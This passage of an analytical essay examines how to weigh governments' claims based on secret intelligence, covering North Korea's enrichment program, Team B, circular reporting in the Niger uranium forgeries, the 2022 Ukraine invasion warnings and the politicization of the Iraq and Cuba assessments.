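In 2026 Albright and Faragasso (2026), in *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, identified a probable test site for the conventional explosives in nuclear bombs about a kilometer from the tunnels. The discovery doesn't vindicate the 1998 claim, which was about making plutonium underground. It also depends on an inference, from craters, the layout of the site and what unnamed officials told their institute, and another group had read the same site as a missile launch site. 38 North

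38 North, a website that analyzes North Korea, found two underground complexes at Yongbyon. *Underground Areas Identified at the Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2019) cautioned that nobody could tell their purpose from a distance and recommended that future inspectors examine them.

### North Korea's uranium

In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium, which would give it a route to a bomb besides plutonium. American officials said that North Korean diplomats had admitted this in a meeting in Pyongyang, but North Korea denied it. That November the CIA told Congress that the North had been seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials and was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

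In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, who coordinated American intelligence on North Korea, told senators that the agencies had only moderate confidence that the country's uranium enrichment program existed. His office soon explained that the agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had sought the ability to enrich uranium, and moderate confidence that the effort was continuing.

In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, an enrichment plant. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) described the plant as modern and reported that his hosts said its 2,000 centrifuges were making reactor fuel. He had expected a few small groups of centrifuges (quoted in Deccan Herald). In slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, he argued that such a plant takes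 many years to develop and that North Korea had probably built and tested the system elsewhere first.

| Part of the claim | What officials said in 2002 | What the 2010 visit showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | North Korea was pursuing enrichment | It had a plant that must have taken years of work | Vindicated |
| Timing | A bomb-scale plant might be running by mid-decade | The plant was recently finished, though an earlier one may have existed elsewhere | Unresolved |

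The 2007 change in confidence made the agencies' assessment less accurate, since the effort was almost certainly continuing. But moderate confidence was reasonable for a judgment based on old purchases.

The inference that was wrong about Iraq was right about North Korea, which had also bought aluminum abroad, from Russia and Germany. One difference is that North Korea had dealt with Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani official who ran a nuclear smuggling network. Pakistan's former president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in his 2006 memoir that Khan had supplied the North with centrifuges in 2000, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. Aluminum tubes have many uses, but a state that buys centrifuges from a nuclear smuggler almost certainly wants to enrich uranium.

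### Team B

Analysts can also infer a hidden threat from how they believe an adversary thinks. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, use the agency's secret files to reassess Soviet nuclear strategy. The organizers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did, and gave them twelve weeks. Their report was *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976).

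Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, thought that official analysts relied too much on satellites and other technical sources. It also thought they assumed that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans, an error known as mirror-imaging. Team B gave more weight to Soviet doctrine and conduct, and concluded that Moscow believed it could fight and win a nuclear war.

Several of their inferences failed. They expected the Soviet Union to build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had built fewer than half that number. They also argued that so many bombers, added to another new type, would exceed what Moscow needed against Europe and China. Part of their case that the Backfire threatened the United States therefore depended on a wrong forecast.

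Team B also took heavily protected Soviet command posts as clear evidence that Moscow wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war. But the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes Soviet commanders who understood how devastating such a war would be and had accepted deterrence by the late 1960s. Soviet analysts made a similar inference from weak protection. They saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos were thinly protected and close together, and concluded that the missiles were for a first strike.

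Former officials may remember their own side as more defensive than it was, so Soviet documents are better evidence. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used them to show that American estimates greatly overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. Podvig concluded that the Soviet Union could not have carried out a successful first strike and had probably never tried to acquire the ability. His criticism applies to American estimates in general, including the official ones, which Team B had argued were too mild.

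The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025) defends Team B, arguing that mirror-imaging and the other faults the team identified still distort American assessments. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the team represented only one segment of opinion but agreed that the official estimates needed improvement. Team B was right to warn about mirror-imaging, but it replaced one assumption about Soviet thinking with another that was no easier to test.

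### When finding nothing becomes evidence

Team B drew its strangest inference from a lack of evidence. The Soviet navy was spending heavily on ways to find American missile submarines without relying on sound, but American agencies had seen no working system. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret, but none has come to light.

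Treating an empty search as evidence of a hidden program breaks a basic rule of probability. If finding the program would have made the claim more likely, failing to find it must make the claim less likely, even if only slightly. Suppose a program has a 50 percent chance of existing, and a search would find it 60 percent of the time if it did. An empty search lowers the chance to 29 percent. If the state hides things so well that the search would succeed only 10 percent of the time, the chance still falls slightly, to 47 percent.

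Silence can be evidence of hidden activity when people with nothing to hide would have spoken. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he inferred correctly that the United States was working on a bomb.

Before the Iraq war, American analysts treated even contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Colin Powell cited intercepted orders to clean a site before inspectors arrived as proof of a cover-up. According to Helfont, Iraqi records later showed that officials had feared inspectors would find traces of a long-abandoned program. Saddam Hussein also refused to open up the security agency that had once hidden his weapons, and analysts assumed that he was still hiding them. He refused because the agency protected him against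 coups and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Whenever Iraq admitted to a past deception, analysts took this as further proof of dishonesty, which left Iraq few ways to show that it had disarmed.

The analysts had good reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had fooled them before. In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated program. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to 30,165. Foreign governments had likewise watched North Korea's nuclear complex for decades, but Hecker's visit to the enrichment plant there still surprised the world.

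The agencies were right not to treat Iraq's apparent inactivity as proof that it had disarmed. In 1990 they had given too much weight to finding nothing, but by 2002 they gave it almost none. The absence of evidence deserved more weight once UN inspectors were back in Iraq and could visit sites the agencies had only been able to photograph. The WMD Commission accepted that hidden weapons had been a reasonable hypothesis, but it criticized analysts for coming to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have them.

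## When does agreement between sources count as corroboration?

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq looked strong partly because defectors, purchases, documents and friendly intelligence services all seemed to support the same conclusion. But two reports corroborate each other only if one could have been wrong while the other was right, and that depends on where each one's information originally came from.

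### Counting origins

In the earlier example, a claim had a 20 percent chance of being true, and a report turned up for 60 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. One such report raised the chance to 43 percent, because out of 1,000 such claims it would turn up for 120 true ones and 160 false ones. If a second report has a separate origin, it will turn up for 60 percent of those 120 and 20 percent of those 160, which leaves 72 true claims and 32 false ones. A third separate report leaves about 43 true claims and 6 false ones, so a claim supported by all three has an 87 percent chance of being true.

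If all three reports come from one informant, the second and third appear whenever the first does, whether the claim is true or false. The count stays at 120 true claims and 160 false ones, so the chance that a claim is true stays at 43 percent.

Many real cases fall between fully independent reports and pure repetition. Suppose there is an even chance that each later report repeats an earlier one. Among claims that already have a first report, a second would then appear for 80 percent of the true ones and 60 percent of the false ones. The second report is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, down from 3 times if the reports were independent.

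| Origin of the three reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate origins | 27 | 87 percent |
| Even chance that each later report is a repeat | About 5.3 | 57 percent |
| One informant | 3 | 43 percent |

An official who says that three sources agree has therefore told the public little until he says how each of them came to know.

Hearing from one informant through several channels is still somewhat useful. If three translators produce the same text, a translation error becomes unlikely, though the informant may still be lying. Two informants who have never met can share a cause of error, such as a rumor both heard or an interviewer who asked both the same leading question. Pasechnik and Alibek count as independent sources about their own work, because it is hard to think of one mistake that would have produced both accounts.

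Agreement can also come from the way an agency chooses its sources. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that analysts and collectors assumed that anyone who denied Iraq had weapons was lying or ignorant, but valued people who reported weapons. If ten informants know nothing and guess, about five will say that the weapons exist, and an agency that discards the other five will have five sources that agree.

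### The papers from Niger

Circular reporting occurs when one source's story comes back through several channels and is counted as several sources. The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger fits this pattern almost exactly.

A foreign intelligence service had sent the CIA reports of a deal. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of papers describing the sale. A seller wanted 15,000 euros for the papers. In November a French foreign ministry official told American diplomats that France believed Iraq had attempted the purchase. By December, someone reading the file could have counted the foreign service, the documents and the French government as separate sources.

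In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the papers about Iraq seeking uranium were forgeries. At about the same time, the Americans learned that France had based its first assessment on the same papers. The WMD Commission records that the CIA then traced the three original reports to the forgeries as well and withdrew them. A forger can produce such papers whether or not Iraq wants uranium, so even the one source they shared was almost no evidence that it did.

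The forged papers contained obvious errors. One gave the wrong weekday for a meeting, calling a Friday a Wednesday. A State Department analyst became suspicious as soon as he saw the papers, because a companion document with the same stamp described Iraq and Iran joining in a military campaign against the major powers. A CIA representative apparently picked up a copy at an interagency meeting that October and filed it in a vault without passing it on. The CIA's analysts told the Senate committee that they hadn't sought the papers because they thought the foreign intelligence service had already given them the text word for word. If they believed that, they had reason to see that the reports and the papers shared an origin, and that checking the papers would also check the reports.

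President Bush told the public in January 2003 that "the British government has learned" of Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium. The CIA had told Congress the previous October that the British had exaggerated the claim. According to the Senate committee, a White House official and a CIA official agreed to cite the British paper because it was already public and would not reveal American secrets. Listeners had no way to know this and could reasonably have taken the statement as an ally's separate finding.

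After the forgery came out, the Defense Intelligence Agency told the defense secretary that three other pieces of evidence remained. A former American ambassador had reported that a prime minister of Niger thought an Iraqi delegation was interested in uranium. A Navy report placed uranium bound for Iraq in a warehouse in Benin, where an American officer had since seen only bales of cotton, though he had no radiation detector. The third item was a fax found on a Somali businessman that did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger. These items may well have had separate origins, but a report with a separate origin corroborates a claim only as far as its content supports that claim. In April the National Intelligence Council judged that neither the warehouse report nor the delegation's visit was credible evidence of a recent or impending sale.

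### Estimates built on estimates

The Senate committee used the term "layering" for building an assessment mainly on earlier assessments, with little new reporting. It accepted that analysts often have to do this. The fault lies in leaving out the doubts attached to the earlier assessments, so that later ones treat a guess as an established premise.

Its best example is Iraq's supposed chemical stockpile. Analysts saw a particular tanker truck and judged it a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons work. Largely because of the truck, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. The October estimate relied largely on that judgment to conclude that Iraq had restarted production and probably held at least 100 metric tons of agent, possibly as much as 500, much of it added in the past year. The estimate hedged the size of the stockpile but left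 out the doubts about the truck and the shipments. The uncertainties multiply here, as they did with the aluminum tubes, but readers could not account for this because the estimate did not show that its conclusion rested on a chain of uncertain judgments.

Layering and circular reporting reinforce each other when the same claim repeatedly reaches the same reader. The WMD Commission noticed this in the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence summary the president receives each morning. Frequent reports on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when they came from a single source.

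Agreement among the agencies was weak evidence for a similar reason. The estimate did not go through the usual review by outside experts, and the council's vice chairman later said that outsiders would have been "an amen chorus" because nobody held a different view. He may have been right, but if the experts had based their views on the same history of Iraqi deceit and the same thin reporting, their agreement would have shown only that the premise was widely shared.

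### The warnings about Ukraine

The most important vindicated warning since the Cold War was the one from American and British officials that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. It concerned an attack rather than a hidden weapon, but it still counts as a claim based on secret evidence because the public could not inspect the main evidence of Vladimir Putin's intentions.

Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *The Ukraine War*, note that governments normally use intelligence in secret to inform their own officials, but that before Russia's invasion the American and British governments used it in public to influence others. In December 2021 the Washington Post reported an American assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with an estimated 175,000 troops, as early as the start of 2022. In January American officials warned that Russia would stage a fake attack as a pretext, and Britain described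 a plot to install a pro-Moscow government in Kyiv. By the time Russia invaded, the public had seen maps of the invasion's expected course, details of Russian formations and possible dates (Euronews, 2022).

Outsiders could check a good deal of this. The private American company Maxar sold satellite photographs of the camps, and people near the border posted videos of military convoys. Maxar used its own satellites, so its photographs could have contradicted the government's. But *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022) points out that the satellite photographs published with the Post's December story came from an unclassified American intelligence document. Those photographs were therefore not independent evidence for the officials' warning.

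The evidence of Putin's intent stayed secret. Former officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the United States could listen to Putin himself. They thought American agencies had more likely intercepted other people's messages as his orders spread through the Russian government and armed forces. If so, the sources had closer access to Putin's orders than to Putin himself.

| Part of the warning | What officials expected | Could outsiders check it beforehand? | Outcome |
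|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Up to 175,000 troops | Largely, from commercial images | About right |
| Readiness | Able to attack in early 2022 | Partly, from the arrival of support units | Right |
| Intent | A full-scale invasion aimed at Kyiv | Hardly at all | Right |
| Date | 20 January, 16 February, or before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February | No | Too early, by days or weeks |
| Course of the war | Russia could take Kyiv quickly | No | Wrong |

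Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Under the rule we set out earlier, the claim counts as vindicated, because the invasion was its main point and nobody needed the original sources to confirm it.

### Why allies doubted it

Few governments disputed the troop numbers. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, a commentary published by the British defense institute RUSI on the day of the invasion, called the build-up undeniable but said that Russia's intentions had remained hidden. The troops could have been there to invade or to bluff. Russia had massed perhaps 80,000 of them near Ukraine in April 2021 without invading, so a large build-up alone was only modest evidence of a coming invasion. *One year on*, a retrospective by a project that tracked both armies, says that unusual Russian activity led the project to raise the probability of war to an "even chance" in October and November 2021. Watching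 the forces probably could not have justified much more confidence at that stage.

Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022) quotes the Post's later account, in which Paris and Berlin remembered the emphatic American claims about Iraq, and some allies thought Washington had just badly overestimated the Afghan government's ability to survive. LRT's *Only Brits and Balts were onboard* (2022) relays the same account. Both pages rely on the Post's interviews with more than three dozen officials, so they count as one source. Some of those officials were also describing their own success, which gives them a reason to remember it as clearer than it was. The December 2021 report does not have this weakness, because the Post printed it before anyone knew the outcome.

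Some doubters had reasons other than mistrust. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, report that French military intelligence had followed the build-up closely but thought Russia would lose so much by conquering Ukraine that it would choose another course. They call this mirror-imaging, the error Team B had found in official American estimates. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, thought the build-up was psychological pressure and feared that talk of war would wreck the economy. His commanders expected an attack from the occupied east and thought the Russian forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began.

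### What the warning got wrong

The French correctly expected an invasion of Ukraine to be costly for Russia but wrongly concluded that Putin would not order one. American analysts predicted his decision but underestimated the cost, thinking that Kyiv could easily fall. Ukraine's security council secretary recalled hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days, and Washington reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment".

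Russian planners had expected a quick victory too. The two sides had opposite interests and separate files, yet they agreed and were both wrong. Gustafson and colleagues note that analysts can count tanks and aircraft but find training, morale and leadership much harder to judge before a battle. They add that Russia's performance in Crimea and Syria was a poor guide to the rest of its army. The two sides may therefore have agreed because they shared a habit of measuring what was easy to see. Gustafson and colleagues also suggest that the sudden collapse in Afghanistan had made American analysts too pessimistic about Ukraine.

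The smaller charges are harder to judge. Officers of Ukraine's security service defected early in the war, which supports the claim that Russia had recruited inside the state but does not confirm the particular plot that Britain described.

### Accurate, or easier to believe?

The public photographs contributed little to the warning's accuracy about Russia's intent. According to the officials, secret intelligence had pointed to a major attack as early as October 2021, well before the campaign of public warnings began. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that intelligence collected by states mattered just as much as the abundant open information. Britain's agreement is also hard to weigh from outside. Its agencies collected their own intelligence on Russian plans, but they also share a great deal with the Americans, and nobody has published enough to show how much of the British judgment was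 independent.

Being able to check the claims did more to convince people, but only of the parts they could check. When Moscow announced in February that its troops were withdrawing, Britain's chief of defense intelligence said that the build-up was continuing, and anyone with recent commercial images could test both statements. Yet the same images did not persuade Paris, Berlin or Kyiv that Putin would attack. French military intelligence changed its mind only on the evening before the invasion, when allies passed it more intelligence.

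The American and British agencies' accurate troop count showed that they were watching carefully and reporting honestly on something outsiders could verify, which is a reason to give their other statements somewhat more weight. The count did not show that they could tell what Putin intended, just as Alibek's knowledge of Soviet laboratories gave him no knowledge of Iraqi ones.

Officials were probably more careful in their claims about the build-up because an invented division would have been missing from the next day's photographs. That care did not extend to claims that photographs could not check. Gustafson and colleagues report that later American disclosures about Russia sometimes rested on low or medium confidence, and they quote an official who said, "It doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about it."

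## Did agencies and politicians push claims up or down?

Officials who hold secret evidence decide how much of it to publish and in what words, so they can make a threat look larger or smaller than the evidence supports. Politicization means bending intelligence judgments, or their presentation, towards what policymakers want. Freedman describes a long American tradition of overstatement, going back to 1947, when Senator Arthur Vandenberg advised President Harry Truman to "scare the hell" out of Americans if he wanted their support against communism. But leaders had seldom based a case for war on detailed intelligence estimates, because the wars they joined usually began with an attack everyone could see. Freedman considers the prominence of such estimates in the case for invading Iraq unprecedented.

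### The estimate and the White Paper

On 4 October 2002, three days after the National Intelligence Council issued its secret estimate on Iraq, CIA director George Tenet published an unclassified White Paper on the same subject. The Carnegie Endowment found that the White Paper dropped many of the estimate's hedges and dissents. The Senate Intelligence Committee also compared the two texts, and the table shows the main differences.

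| Subject | Secret estimate | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Chemical production | "We assess" that Iraq has restarted it | Iraq has restarted it |
| Germ weapons | "We judge" that Iraq has some agents and several ways to deliver them | Iraq has them, and could use them "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
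| Aluminum tubes | Most agencies link them to a nuclear program; the Energy Department disagrees | "Most intelligence specialists" think they are for centrifuges; some disagree |
| Small drones | Probably for germ weapons; the Air Force disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for germ weapons |
| Attacks on the United States | Probable if Saddam Hussein feared for his regime's survival, or possibly for revenge | No such condition |

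In the secret text, the agencies thought Iraq would probably attempt attacks on American soil if Saddam feared an attack that threatened his regime. The White Paper mentioned the possible attacks but left out this condition. The omission mattered a great deal because Congress was about to vote on war, and an invasion was bound to make Saddam fear for his regime.

The phrase "most intelligence specialists" was also misleading. The majority on the tubes included two agencies that mainly collect intercepts and satellite images. The other agencies split evenly, with the government's centrifuge experts among the doubters.

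Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, complained that the changes "broke all in one direction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. He was nearly right, but a few cuts made the public text milder.

One of the two reasons officials gave the committee for the cuts was that nobody had yet decided which agency would appear as the author. The intelligence officer who oversaw the White Paper said he had therefore told the drafters to avoid "we". The committee compared this with a 1998 White Paper on Iraq, which used "we" only once but still expressed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently".

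The second reason was that naming an agency that thought the tubes were for rockets would have shown Iraq that this was a believable cover story. But the White Paper disclosed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so leaving out the agency's name mostly hid how well qualified those specialists were. A committee aide said that neither Tenet nor the acting head of the National Intelligence Council could explain who had added the words about the American homeland.

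The estimate was already too certain in places. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks instead of the usual months. A CIA germ weapons analyst told the committee that its opening statement, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, should have included the words "we assess". A State Department analyst thought the summary was less careful than the full text, and said many readers never get past the summary.

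The government began work on the White Paper before the estimate, though it presented the paper as the estimate's public version. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008) published a draft from July 2002, two months before senators asked for an estimate. The draft had the same illustrations as the final paper and much of the same argument. Prados found that the later changes all added charges against Iraq or sharpened existing ones. The British government's paper changed in a similar way between a June draft and a more somber final version in September.

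The Senate committee had already traced the American paper to May 2002, when the CIA's deputy director requested it after a White House meeting. The officer who oversaw the paper said his staff later found its summary weak and replaced it with declassified judgments from the estimate. By his account, only the summary came from the estimate. The sequence shows that the administration wanted a public case against Iraq before it had a joint judgment from its agencies, and that senators asked for that judgment. It doesn't show that the drafters disbelieved what they wrote. Prados also infers that the CIA rewrote the paper to suit Pentagon officials, because the changes resemble suggestions in a Pentagon memo. The resemblance is suggestive, but a record of the drafters using the memo would be stronger evidence.

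### The charge against Cuba

In February 2002 John Bolton, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, wanted to say in a speech that Cuba had a developmental program for offensive germ weapons and was helping other hostile states with theirs. Christian Westermann, the germ weapons specialist in the department's intelligence bureau, had to send the text to the CIA for clearance. He attached a note saying that the bureau disagreed, and he suggested weaker wording.

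The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Nomination of John R. Bolton* (2005) contains the e-mails and testimony about what followed. Bolton summoned Westermann and rebuked him. Thomas Fingar, the acting head of the bureau (INR), recalled Bolton saying that he would not let a "mid-level INR munchkin analyst" tell him what he could say. Fingar apologized to Bolton by e-mail that evening, although he later testified that Westermann had broken no rule. Over the following months Bolton asked three of the bureau's managers to move Westermann to other work, and all refused. He also tried and failed to have the national intelligence officer for Latin America removed.

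The rest of the intelligence community also objected to Bolton's text. A CIA analyst told his office, "Our intelligence information cannot support Bolton's message." The agencies eventually cleared a statement that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort" and had provided other states with biotechnology that could support weapons work. They cut his call for international inspectors. Bolton had recently led the American rejection of an inspection system for the germ weapons treaty, and Westermann had pointed out the inconsistency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bolton Hearings Highlight Internal Differences on Cuba's Biological Weapons*.

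Replacing "program" with "effort" reduced the scale of the claim. Carl Ford, the head of the intelligence bureau, explained that a program would have test sites, factories and specialized military units. An effort meant only that Cuba was doing some of the necessary research.

Bolton gave the speech on 6 May 2002. Brugger (2002) noted in *U.S. Says Cuba Has Limited Germ Weapons Effort* that his language was close to what Carl Ford had told a Senate committee in March. But Bolton introduced the sentence with "Here is what we now know", which presented the agencies' belief as knowledge. Unnamed officials told newspapers that the intelligence was "broad and deep". Three days later the CIA reissued its earlier, more limited assessment to senior officials.

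The accusation had an obvious political use. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought it might blunt efforts in Congress to relax the trade embargo on Cuba (Johnson (2002), in *Talk of germ weapons in Cuba jolts Congress*). Graham was describing a possible effect and may not have believed it was the motive.

The Republican majority on the Foreign Relations Committee found no evidence that Bolton had sought to manipulate intelligence. In their view, he objected to Westermann going behind his back, and he eventually accepted the agencies' wording. The Democrats answered that three witnesses remembered Bolton complaining about the substance. The majority is right that the clearance process worked, because the agencies weakened the sentence before the public heard it. But the Democrats' records include Westermann's testimony that he began to "double-think" his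 work to avoid making trouble. An analyst who does that may leave out his next objection without any record of it.

In 2004 the agencies reassessed the evidence on Cuba. They used stricter standards adopted after the failure in Iraq, according to a New York Times report cited in Arms Control Wonk's *New Assessment of Cuban BW Effort*. The State Department's 2005 report to Congress on treaty compliance, as CubaNet (2005) described it, said the agencies now unanimously found it unclear whether Cuba had an active germ weapons effort. They were also unsure whether it had ever had one, according to Global Policy Forum.

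Jeffrey Lewis, in *Cuba BW "Program" Redux*, thought the revision was mostly cosmetic, meant to make it harder for Bolton to exaggerate. If so, the agencies had softened their wording for a political reason of their own. The published finding weakens that reading, because the agencies doubted that the effort existed, in addition to declining to call it a program.

Bolton told Congress that the intelligence problems, including a mild assessment from 1998, were partly the fault of Ana Belén Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior Cuba analyst, who was convicted in 2002 of spying for Cuba (UPI (2004)). A spy inside an agency would be a source of downward pressure on its claims. But in a 1998 report quoted by NTI, her agency said that Cuba's laboratories could support at least the research stage of a weapons program. Montes also could not have drafted the 2004 estimate, though her earlier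 work may have stayed in the files.

The claim that Cuba was doing germ weapons research is unresolved. The agencies backed away from their own evidence, which Bolton himself later called "problematic" because of doubts about the sources' access and reliability, but their retreat does not establish what Cuba was doing. Fidel Castro denied the charge and offered former president Jimmy Carter, and any specialist he chose, access to any research center. Such a tour could not have cleared Cuba, because germ weapons research is easy to hide. Condoleezza Rice made the same point. This means a government falsely accused of such research has almost no way to prove its innocence.

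### Restraint towards Moscow and Baghdad

In 1989 the White House had much better evidence against the Soviet Union but said nothing in public. President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December and did not mention Pasechnik's disclosures. Hoffman notes what else was on the agenda: the Berlin Wall had fallen three weeks earlier, the future of Germany was open, and Gorbachev was losing power at home.

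Bush apparently had a diplomatic interest in restraint, though the reasoning here is inference. He wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on Germany and on arms treaties. An accusation would have forced Gorbachev either to deny it, which would have cast doubt on every other promise he made, or to admit it and confront his own generals. A public accusation would also have given American opponents of any treaty with Moscow a strong argument. Bush also had reason to wait because he had only one defector's account, just five weeks old, and the British had barely begun to question the defector.

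This second reason had faded by the following spring, yet the Americans and British still kept their protest of May 1990 out of public view. Bush discussed the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and in July James Baker gave the Soviet foreign minister a second paper on it. The two governments thus pressed Moscow repeatedly while saying nothing to their own publics. They also did not interfere with the agencies' judgment, and the CIA went on summarizing Pasechnik's account. Private pressure had a drawback, because the Soviets kept denying the program while they removed evidence of it, but a public accusation might only have made them remove it faster.

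Western governments had been even more forgiving of Iraq in the 1980s. Freedman writes that they all wanted good relations with Baghdad and showed no inclination to respond to evidence of its forbidden weapons. They regretted Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds, but not enough to disturb relations they considered constructive and lucrative.

How much a government publicizes a claim is a poor guide to how good its evidence is. Pasechnik's account was far stronger than Curveball's, but the public heard almost nothing of it in 1990, while Powell presented Curveball's story to the Security Council. The difference in publicity came largely from what each administration wanted from the country it was accusing.

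### What the agencies stood to gain

Agencies also have their own reasons to raise or lower a claim, and the strongest is probably fear of blame. Suppose an agency expects nine times as much blame for missing a real threat as for raising a false alarm. If the chance that the threat is real is *p*, its expected blame is 9*p* if it stays silent and 1 − *p* if it warns. These are equal when *p* is 10 percent, so the agency protects itself best by warning whenever the chance is higher. Many of its warnings will then be false, even if every analyst is honest. This can also be a sensible policy for the public when a missed threat would be catastrophic, but only if the warning states the odds. The cuts to the White Paper removed words that conveyed them.

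The figures are invented, but American agencies had good reason to fear missing a threat. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, and Prados argues that they overcompensated afterwards. For example, they could not account for every long-range Iraqi missile, so they assumed that Iraq was hiding a force of them. Tenet later wrote, "In many ways, we were prisoners of our own history." Freedman observes that in the 1990s people who assumed Iraq had more weapons than it declared were rarely proved wrong. UN inspectors were in Iraq to check until December 1998. After they left, analysts kept the same suspicion but got far fewer corrections.

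One CIA paper shows how the fear of missing a threat could push claims up. In June 2002 the agency's Counterterrorism Center published an assessment of Iraq's links with al-Qaeda. The CIA's head of analysis told the Senate committee that she had asked the writers to "lean far forward" and stretch the evidence as far as it would go. The writers explained in an opening note that their approach was "purposefully aggressive", because any link between two such enemies could be very dangerous. Four days after publication, somebody complained to the CIA's ombudsman for politicization that the paper hid how far the agency's regional analysts disagreed. Still, the note told readers that they were getting a worst case, a warning the White Paper did not include.

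Protecting sources can push public claims up or down. It helped keep Pasechnik's revelations private, and the CIA warned Bolton's office that a speech on Cuba would bring its information under scrutiny. But secrecy was also the stated reason the White Paper did not name the agencies that dissented. When an agency publishes its conclusion but not its disagreements, the claim looks stronger than it is.

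Money is a weaker explanation. A frightening estimate helps an agency ask for a larger budget, but the State and Energy departments' intelligence offices could have used the same argument and still dissented on Iraq's aluminum tubes. Money can also affect judgment by determining whether analysts are assigned to watch for a threat, as when Western governments closed their germ weapons intelligence desks after 1969.

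### Politics or error?

The dispute over why the Iraq claims were wrong is largely about how far politics shaped them. Chaim Kaufmann blamed senior officials. Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, argues more generally in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders are most likely to bend intelligence after they have publicly committed themselves to a policy that faces strong opposition at home. His argument fits the timing in 2002, when the agencies' language hardened as the White House began to argue for war, although little new information had arrived. Paul Pillar, the intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia who oversaw the White Paper, said in a talk quoted by Prados that successful politicization is almost always subtle. Analysts want to avoid the unpleasantness of giving policymakers unwelcome assessments.

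Prados offers evidence of the process Pillar describes. Vice President Dick Cheney repeatedly sent his CIA briefers back for more information and visited the agency almost a dozen times. Iraq's foreign minister, whom the CIA had recruited, and Iraqi scientists all denied that the weapons existed. The agencies largely discounted them but used claims from exiles that the CIA itself distrusted. When a former ambassador returned from Niger doubtful about the uranium story, the CIA circulated his report routinely but never briefed Cheney on it, though he had asked about the story. Tenet said this was because the report settled nothing. That is plausible, since it also contained the remark about an Iraqi delegation that some officials read as support for the story.

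The WMD Commission found that no analyst had changed a judgment because of political pressure, though it accepted that the atmosphere before the Iraq war did not encourage doubt. The Senate committee also found no evidence of pressure and concluded that Cheney's visits were not attempts to apply it. A former Pentagon desk officer told the committee's staff that pressure had occurred, but she had no direct knowledge of any. The Defense Intelligence Agency analyst she named as a victim denied that anyone had asked him to change a briefing on Iraq. Several analysts who wrote the estimate said that more time would have improved its wording but not changed their main judgments. Much of the text came from papers the agencies had already written.

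Robert Jervis, a political scientist, also stressed analysts' errors in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). Agencies in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had the weapons, though they were under no pressure from Washington's politics. Analysts had reasonably inferred from Saddam's past deceptions that he was still hiding something, but they failed to test the inference. Jervis thought better methods would have made the analysts less certain but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

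The two sides disagree partly about how much weight to give analysts' denials that their work was politicized. Pillar said that analysts would be reluctant to admit it. If so, they would give much the same answer whether or not it had happened, and the inquiries learned little by asking them. But if both admissions and denials count as signs of politicization, no interview can be evidence against it, a weakness that the CIA's case against Iraq shared.

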